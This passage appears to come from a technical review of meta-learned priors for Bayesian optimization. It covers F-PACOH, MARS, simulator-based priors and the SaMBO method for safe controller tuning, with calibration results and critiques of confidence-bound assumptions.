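A calculation shows why some reduction is necessary. If the learned kernel has the same shape as the hyper-prior's but a hundredth of its variance, the divergence at 20 measurement points is 20 × 1.81, or about 36, which adds 11.8 to the objective at full weight. Even if the functions do vary that little around the learned mean, the narrow prior improves the likelihood term by only about 1.81 (ignoring observation noise), so F-PACOH would reject a correct prior unless κ were below about 0.15. This threshold depends on the number of measurement points, which the user chooses.

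The PAC-Bayesian bound therefore does not carry over as stated. Even without κ, the average over random sets is smaller than the supremum in the exact divergence. In the example above, the exact divergence is infinite because each additional point adds 1.81. The bound motivates the objective, but the evidence that F-PACOH works is experimental.

Random measurement points also cover a space less well as its dimension grows. The researchers tested the method on problems with up to 10 input dimensions and do not expect it to work above about 50, for instance on images. Drawing 10 uniform points for each of 10 tasks in each of 8,000 iterations gives 800,000 points. A grid with that many points would have about four per axis in 10 dimensions, but only 1.3 per axis in 50.

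### Calibration and likelihood

For the one-dimensional functions, the researchers plotted how often intervals at each confidence level contained the true values after one observation and after eight. PACOH-MAP was grossly overconfident and a plain GP was consistently underconfident, while F-PACOH stayed close to the stated levels. They then compared the methods on six problems, three of which are randomized versions of standard test functions. The other three involve tuning the settings of GLMNET (regularized linear models), RPart (decision trees) and XGBoost (boosted trees). The "simple learned GP" in the table has a constant mean and a squared exponential kernel, with parameters that maximize the marginal likelihood of the old tasks. A higher log-likelihood is better.

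| Problem (input dimensions) | Calibration error: F-PACOH | PACOH-MAP | Simple learned GP | Plain GP | Log-likelihood: F-PACOH | Simple learned GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin (2) | 0.095 | 0.105 | 0.112 | 0.123 | −1.85 | −3.74 |
| Camelback (2) | 0.046 | 0.054 | 0.069 | 0.085 | −0.24 | 0.40 |
| Hartmann (6) | 0.049 | 0.085 | 0.062 | 0.089 | 1.45 | 1.31 |
| GLMNET (2) | 0.124 | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.123 | 1.69 | 1.41 |
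| RPart (4) | 0.125 | 0.151 | 0.137 | 0.150 | 1.60 | 1.61 |
| XGBoost (10) | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.107 | 0.182 | 1.05 | 1.59 |

F-PACOH has a lower calibration error than PACOH-MAP on all six problems and the lowest of all methods on four. On GLMNET, the plain GP's error is 0.001 lower than F-PACOH's. On Hartmann, the lowest error is 0.044, achieved by ABLR, a Bayesian linear regression on features learned from the old tasks.

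Some of the gains over PACOH-MAP are surprisingly small, given how badly its intervals failed in one dimension. The choice of test points may be the reason, but the F-PACOH paper describes that choice inconsistently. According to the text, the test points were half of those that GP-UCB had collected on each test task, which would again favour regions near the data, but the table captions state that they were sampled uniformly.

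F-PACOH also has a higher log-likelihood than PACOH-MAP on all six problems, but the simple learned GP beats F-PACOH on Camelback and XGBoost and matches it on RPart. This fits the suspicion in the PACOH paper that the marginal likelihood guards against overfitting as long as the prior has few parameters. A user who wants only good predictions might well start with the simple model.

### Bayesian optimization with the learned prior

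The simple model did worse at guiding a search. In the main experiment, each method learned from GP-UCB runs on 20 earlier tasks (30 for Hartmann) and then searched 10 new functions using the upper-confidence-bound rule. The researchers repeated this with 25 random seeds and measured simple regret, the gap between the optimum and the best value found so far. PACOH-MAP found fairly good values within a few steps and then stopped improving, as one would expect if its narrow intervals excluded the optimum. ABLR and the simple learned GP also stalled early. F-PACOH started about as quickly but kept improving and ended with the lowest regret on all six problems.

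F-PACOH-MAP and PACOH-MAP both keep a single prior, so this comparison is good evidence for the functional penalty. The experiment did not include the full PACOH-GP with its ten priors, so it does not show whether F-PACOH would beat that too.

The researchers tried 128 random configurations of every method on each problem and chose among them by regret on three separate validation tasks. This gave every method the same number of attempts and kept the test tasks out of the selection, but it did not directly target calibration. On a real machine, with 50 trials per search, the procedure would take 128 × 3 × 50 = 19,200 trials for one method on one problem. Here the tuning problems needed only lookups in a table of precomputed results.

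In the lifelong setting, the learner faces ten functions one after another, with 20 trials each. It starts with a plain GP and, after each search, learns a new prior from all runs so far. This setting is harder because there are few tasks at first and because the learner's own choices determine its training data. An overconfident prior leads to a narrow search, which supplies poor data for the next prior. The penalty is strongest early, when this danger is greatest. Its weight, before multiplication by κ, falls from 1.05 after the first run to 0.34 after the ninth.

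Most of the other meta-learners began each run with better predictions than a plain GP but hardly improved during it, and they did not consistently find better solutions by the end. F-PACOH consistently found better solutions, and its results improved as runs accumulated. Its advantage was clearest on Branin, Camelback and RPart. On the other three problems, Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues describe it as "among the best". F-PACOH also started with some help from related tasks, because the researchers had tuned its configuration on validation tasks.

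These comparisons date from 2021, and few-shot Bayesian optimization has since moved towards transformers trained on many earlier tasks. *None To Optima in Few Shots* (2025) compares its method with several of these and with a GP whose kernel parameters come from earlier tasks, but not with F-PACOH. Some newer systems also learn the rule for choosing the next trial. *Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations* (2026) tests such a system against NAP, which trains the model and the rule together. PACOH itself remains in use, for example in *Privacy-Aware Collaborative and Distributed Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which builds on its particle method. Krause's group later used F-PACOH priors in searches with safety constraints, where an overconfident interval can cause damage.

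### Later priors over functions

*MARS* (Lehman Pavasovic, Rothfuss and Krause, 2022) learns the score of the function distribution, which is the gradient of the log-density of the function values at a measurement set. This avoids a GP's assumption that the function values are jointly normal. Approximate inference for BNNs needs only the score, so a neural network can represent the prior without defining a density that integrates to 1.

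The old tasks provide values at only a few inputs, so MARS fits a GP or a BNN to each dataset and trains the score network on random draws from the posterior. The draws vary widely where a task has no data, which keeps the learned prior uncertain there. MARS also limits how steeply the output of each layer of the score network can change with its input, which makes very narrow priors harder to represent because their scores are steep. For a normal distribution with mean zero, the score at h is −h/σ², so its slope is −1 for a standard deviation of 1 and −100 for one of 0.1.

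The clearest gain was on the hematocrit data, where the GP version of MARS had a calibration error of 0.136, about half the plain GP's 0.277. On the coma-scale data it did no better than PACOH-GP. Its error on the Berkeley sensors was also low, at 0.080 against 0.223 for PACOH-NN, but this result is less convincing because the PACOH paper had reported 0.067 for PACOH-NN on the same sensors, so the set-up or tuning probably differed. Replacing the random draws with each GP's mean raised the error on SwissFEL from 0.035 to 0.204 but lowered it on the coma-scale data.

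A simulator can supply the prior without data from earlier tasks. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Bayesian Inference*, Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) draw physical parameters such as mass and length from plausible ranges and run the simulator with each draw. They add a random function from a GP to each result to represent what the simulator leaves out. The resulting functions serve as samples from the prior for a BNN.

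They tested this on a radio-controlled car that had to turn 180° and park about two metres away. The manoeuvre involves drifting, which their simulator does not model. The car learned to park in about half as many attempts with the simulator prior as with a BNN that lacked it.

*Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (Treven, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to gene expression in single cells and the climate in greenhouses, using detailed simulators in place of the real systems. The simple simulators again helped produce better models from little data. Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues found the added GP important for a pendulum and a simulated racing car, whereas Treven and colleagues found a clear benefit only for the pendulum. They suggest that in the other systems, varying the physical parameters already produced a wide enough range of functions. The user chooses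 the variance of the GP, so how far to trust the simulator remains an assumption.

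## Calibration as a condition for safe decisions

In safe Bayesian optimization, every trial must also satisfy an unknown constraint. An engineer might use it to tune a robot's controller while avoiding settings that cause damaging vibrations. An overconfident model may cause an ordinary search to miss the optimum, but here it may lead to a trial that breaks the robot.

### The safety argument

Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, write the problem as minimizing f(x) subject to q(x) ≤ 0. Each trial returns a noisy measurement of both functions, and a separate GP models each one. SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced in 2015, relies on the following argument:

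1. The user knows at least one safe input, where the search can start.
2. The model of q has uniform confidence bounds, μₜ(x) ± βₜ · σₜ(x), which hold with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. The search tries an input only if its pessimistic bound satisfies the constraint, that is, if μₜ(x) + βₜ · σₜ(x) < 0.
4. Whenever the bounds hold, the true value of q at every trial is no higher than the pessimistic bound, and therefore below 0. So with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial is unsafe.

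The user supplies the starting point and the algorithm enforces the rule for trials, so safety depends on the confidence bounds, which must hold uniformly. Even if the GP is correct, an input at the edge of the safe set has a 2.3% chance of violating the constraint when the bounds are two standard deviations from the mean. A search that made 200 trials at such inputs would violate the constraint four or five times on average.

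SafeOpt deliberately samples near the boundary of the safe set. At each step it compares an input that could be the optimum with one whose measurement could enlarge the safe set the most, and evaluates the more uncertain of the two. GoOSE, which Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause introduced in 2019, enlarges the safe set only where this could help find a better optimum.

The group's work on model-based reinforcement learning also assumes a calibrated model, in this case of how a system responds to an agent's actions. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause use this assumption to prove that the agent learns efficiently, but not that it stays safe.

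### Bounds that are too narrow or too wide

Suppose a noise-free measurement gives q = −1 at input 0, and the true value at input 1 is 0.5, which is unsafe. The model is a GP with mean zero, unit variance and a squared exponential kernel. With a lengthscale of 3, it predicts −0.95 at input 1 with a standard deviation of 0.32. The pessimistic bound, two standard deviations above the prediction, is −0.30, so the search may try input 1 and violate the constraint. With a lengthscale of 0.5, only inputs within 0.24 of input 0 count as safe, so the search avoids input 1.

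Wide bounds prevent violations but slow the search. Raising the multiplier to 6.9, the value the GP-UCB formula gave at the thousandth step, shrinks the distance from 0.24 to 0.07. With three controller settings to tune, the initial safe region would be about 35 times smaller in volume.

Even correct bounds can prevent an algorithm from exploring good inputs. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, prove that a GP with a standard kernel, fitted to a single task, can declare inputs safe only near existing data. Further away, its predictions return to the prior, which is too uncertain to rule out a violation. In their example, with ten measurements and a multiplier of 2, no input more than 0.56 from the data can be declared safe, but a second safe region lies more than 0.7 away. A model that also used data from a related task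 correctly classified that region as safe. Whether that prediction is reliable depends entirely on how similar the two tasks are, because the new task has no measurements nearby.

### Choosing a hyper-prior from old tasks

F-PACOH's learned prior reverts to its hyper-prior where data are scarce, so an overconfident hyper-prior is likely to make the search unsafe. Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues' method, SaMBO (safe meta-Bayesian optimization), therefore uses data from earlier tasks to choose the hyper-prior's lengthscale and variance, separately for the objective and the constraint.

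To check calibration, they replay each old search. After every step, they condition the GP on the points observed so far and test it on the remaining ones. For 20 confidence levels between 80% and 100%, they check whether the model's intervals contain at least that share of the remaining points. The calibration score is the fraction of these tests that the model passes, averaged over all steps and tasks. They require a score of 1 for the constraint, which means passing every test, and at least 0.95 for the objective.

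Unlike the calibration error in the F-PACOH paper, this score penalizes only intervals that are too narrow. It is also much stricter than average calibration, because when a single test point remains, that point has to lie inside the 80% interval. The researchers replay each dataset forwards and backwards, so 20 tasks give 40 such tests. A model with exactly 80% coverage would pass all 40, if they were independent, about once in 7,500 attempts, so the requirement favours intervals wider than their stated level requires.

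Among the settings that pass, SaMBO looks for the sharpest, the one with the lowest average posterior standard deviation at the test points.

Evaluating a setting requires many GP computations, so the researchers developed "frontier search" to reduce the number of evaluations. It relies on the fact that a larger kernel variance or a shorter lengthscale generally widens the intervals. If a setting passes, the search discards all settings that are more cautious in both respects, because they would be less sharp; if it fails, the search discards all settings that are less cautious in both. Reducing the worst-case loss of sharpness to an eighth of its initial bound takes at most 27 evaluations, compared with 81 for a grid. But the effect of the lengthscale on calibration is only an empirical regularity. It breaks down when the kernel variance is smaller than the variance of the data, so the researchers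 standardize the data and consider only kernel variances of 1 or more.

F-PACOH then learns a prior for each function, using the selected GP as the hyper-prior, and SafeOpt or GoOSE runs the search. The training objective keeps the functional penalty at its full theoretical weight, whereas the original F-PACOH experiments used at most half that weight. SaMBO does not repeat the calibration check on the learned priors, so their safety depends on the penalty keeping them close enough to the hyper-prior, which passed the check.

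### Tests of SaMBO

Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues tested SaMBO on randomized versions of two benchmark functions, Camelback and Eggholder, and on the Argus, a high-precision positioning system for inspecting semiconductor wafers. They ran the Argus experiments in simulation, which let them deliberately try unsafe settings. The task was to tune three controller gains for accurate positioning while limiting vibrations. The 20 training tasks differed in how far the machine had to move, from 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres.

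The researchers first ran GoOSE on the Argus for 200 steps with each combination of lengthscale and variance in a grid for the constraint model. GoOSE violated no constraints under any setting with a calibration score of 1. Frontier search came close to the best safe setting within 20 evaluations.

They then compared SaMBO with SafeOpt and GoOSE using plain GPs, whose settings they also chose by frontier search. SaMBO approached the optimum much faster in all three environments. On the Camelback problem, GoOSE with a plain GP still had regret above 0.1 after 100 trials, while SaMBO's was around 0.02 or less, even with 10 training tasks instead of 40. Doubling the number of tasks helped more than doubling the number of points per task.

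No method violated the constraint in any run. The learned priors therefore saved trials without causing violations, but the comparison gives no reason to think they are safer than a plain GP with well-chosen settings. There were also too few runs to rule out rare failures. Each method had at least 20 runs per environment, from four or more test tasks with five random seeds each. If 20 independent runs produce no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

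A more serious gap is that the training data, which come from earlier SafeOpt runs with cautious settings, contain only safe points. The calibration check therefore never tests a prediction at an unsafe input, where an error would do the damage. Someone also had to choose safe settings for those runs. Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues warn that SaMBO may fail to ensure safety if it has too little data or if the old tasks differ systematically from the new one. They also expect its advantage to shrink in high dimensions, where old data cover less of the space and the learned prior mostly resembles a plain GP.

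König, Krishnadas and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems*, ran a modified GoOSE on a real motion system with changing payloads and step sizes. They set the kernel parameters and interval widths from prior knowledge of the system, so their work does not test meta-learned priors on hardware. These settings must make the pessimistic bound exceed the safety limit everywhere before any data arrive, so that unknown inputs initially count as unsafe.

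### Kernels with proven confidence bounds

The evidence that SaMBO is calibrated comes from its good performance on earlier tasks. Kassraie, Rothfuss and Krause (2022), in *Meta-Learning Hypothesis Spaces for Sequential Decision-making*, instead learn a kernel and prove that the resulting confidence bounds hold for all inputs and steps at once. Their method, Meta-KeL, assumes that all tasks share one unknown kernel, a combination of kernels from a user-supplied list. If there are enough tasks and their data are diverse enough, the learned combination includes every kernel in the true one with high probability. The learned function space then contains the true function, as the confidence bounds require. Superfluous kernels make the bounds wider than necessary, but with more offline data the bounds become as tight as those for the true kernel. The experiments covered synthetic functions and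 GLMNET tuning, without safety constraints.

Schur, Kassraie and colleagues (2023), in *Lifelong Bandit Optimization*, extend the approach to tasks that arrive one after another. They fit all tasks jointly and penalize each kernel by the combined size of its coefficients across tasks, which tends to keep or drop a kernel for all tasks together. For m tasks with n points each and p candidate kernels, they prove that this recovers exactly the right set with probability at least

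1 − p · exp(−m · (a√n − 1)²), provided that a√n > 1.

The constant a is larger when noise is lower, the data are more diverse and every true kernel contributes clearly to the functions. The number of tasks needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. If a√n = 2, seven tasks are enough for 95% confidence with 50 candidates, and 12 are enough with 5,000.

The theorem's condition on n, the number of points per task, can be demanding. With the noise in the synthetic experiment and the weakest contribution that experiment allows for a true kernel, n must be at least 164, even with ideally diverse data. The experiment had only 10 points from each of up to 30 tasks, with 5 true kernels among 50 candidates. As the number of tasks grew, GP-UCB with the learned kernel still quickly approached the regret of a search that used the true kernel. On a sequence of GLMNET problems, learning the kernel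 also gave lower regret than using all the candidates.

This method would be difficult to use directly in a safe search. To guarantee diverse data, Schur and colleagues begin each task with trials at uniformly random inputs. With 100 trials per task, 10 are random in the first task and 5 in the sixteenth. A safe search cannot try random inputs, so the user would have to collect the data elsewhere, for instance in a simulator. Both papers also require base kernels with finitely many features, fixed in advance. This excludes the squared exponential kernel and the neural-network features that F-PACOH learns.

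Yuan and Doan (2024), in *Bayesian meta learning for trustworthy uncertainty quantification*, assume less about the functions and prove a weaker property. Their method, Trust-Bayes, learns a prior subject to a lower bound on its average coverage over tasks and test inputs drawn independently from fixed distributions. With 20 tasks and 100 test points in each, the bound guarantees only about 60% coverage, even if every interval contained the true value. Guaranteeing 95% would take about 2,000 tasks. The proof also treats the prior as fixed, although the method chooses it using the same data, so strictly the bound requires tasks that were not used to choose the prior.

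### The unknown complexity bound

Even with a learned kernel, the function's RKHS norm remains unknown. Kassraie et al. and Schur et al. assume a known upper bound B on this norm, as SafeOpt's guarantee does. In Chowdhury and Gopalan's confidence bounds, the posterior standard deviation is multiplied by B plus a term for the noise.

In the earlier example, under the lengthscale of 3, any function that is −1 at input 0 and 0.5 at input 1 has a norm of at least 4.57. Using 4.57 as the multiplier would have raised the pessimistic bound at input 1 from −0.30 to 0.54 and blocked the unsafe trial. A poorly chosen kernel can therefore still be safe if B is right for it. Measurements can show that B is too small, because every function that fits them has at least a certain norm, but they cannot confirm that B is large enough, because the function could spike between the measured inputs.

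Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, consider this assumption a central obstacle to using SafeOpt and related algorithms in practice. They also object that implementations typically replace the derived multiplier with a heuristic value, which invalidates the guarantee. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) make the same case to control engineers in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*. They argue that established engineering knowledge gives no reliable way to bound the norm, and show in numerical experiments that both problems can cause safety violations.

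The objection applies to the Zurich group's own experiments. F-PACOH's searches used a multiplier of 2, which Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem can cover only for functions with a norm below 2. SaMBO sets the multiplier so that each interval individually reaches a chosen confidence level.

SaMBO partly addresses this problem, because frontier search also adjusts the kernel variance. With noise-free data, raising the variance from 1 to 6, the top of its range, widens every interval by a factor of about 2.4, just as a larger multiplier would. The old tasks therefore determine the effective width. This is better than relying on a fixed convention, but it only helps if the new constraint is no rougher than the old ones.

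Fiedler, Menn and colleagues propose two remedies. Real-β-SafeOpt computes the multiplier from recent theoretical bounds, which restores the guarantee but still requires B. LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization) replaces B with a limit on how steeply the constraint can change. If the slope in the example never exceeds 2, q must be below 0 at every input less than 0.5 from the one where it was measured as −1, whatever the GP predicts. The user also has to allow for any measurement noise. The GP is then used only to choose among inputs already known to be safe, so a miscalibrated model can slow the search but not make it unsafe. Data cannot confirm the slope limit either, but an engineer is more likely to know how fast a physical quantity can change than to know its norm in a function space.

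Other researchers are trying to narrow the intervals while keeping them valid. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) derives an error bound for GPs with Gaussian noise that is provably tighter than earlier bounds under mild assumptions, so a safe search can allow more inputs.

It is hard to tell how often these problems cause violations on real machines. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) reviewed 110 studies that used Bayesian optimization to tune parameters on hardware. They credit a 2016 paper by Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause with bringing safe Bayesian optimization into the field. They also report that the field still lacks standard benchmark problems, and offer a first set called TuneControl. Until researchers test their methods on shared problems, a record of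 zero violations may be due as much to an easy constraint or a cautious starting point as to a well-calibrated model.
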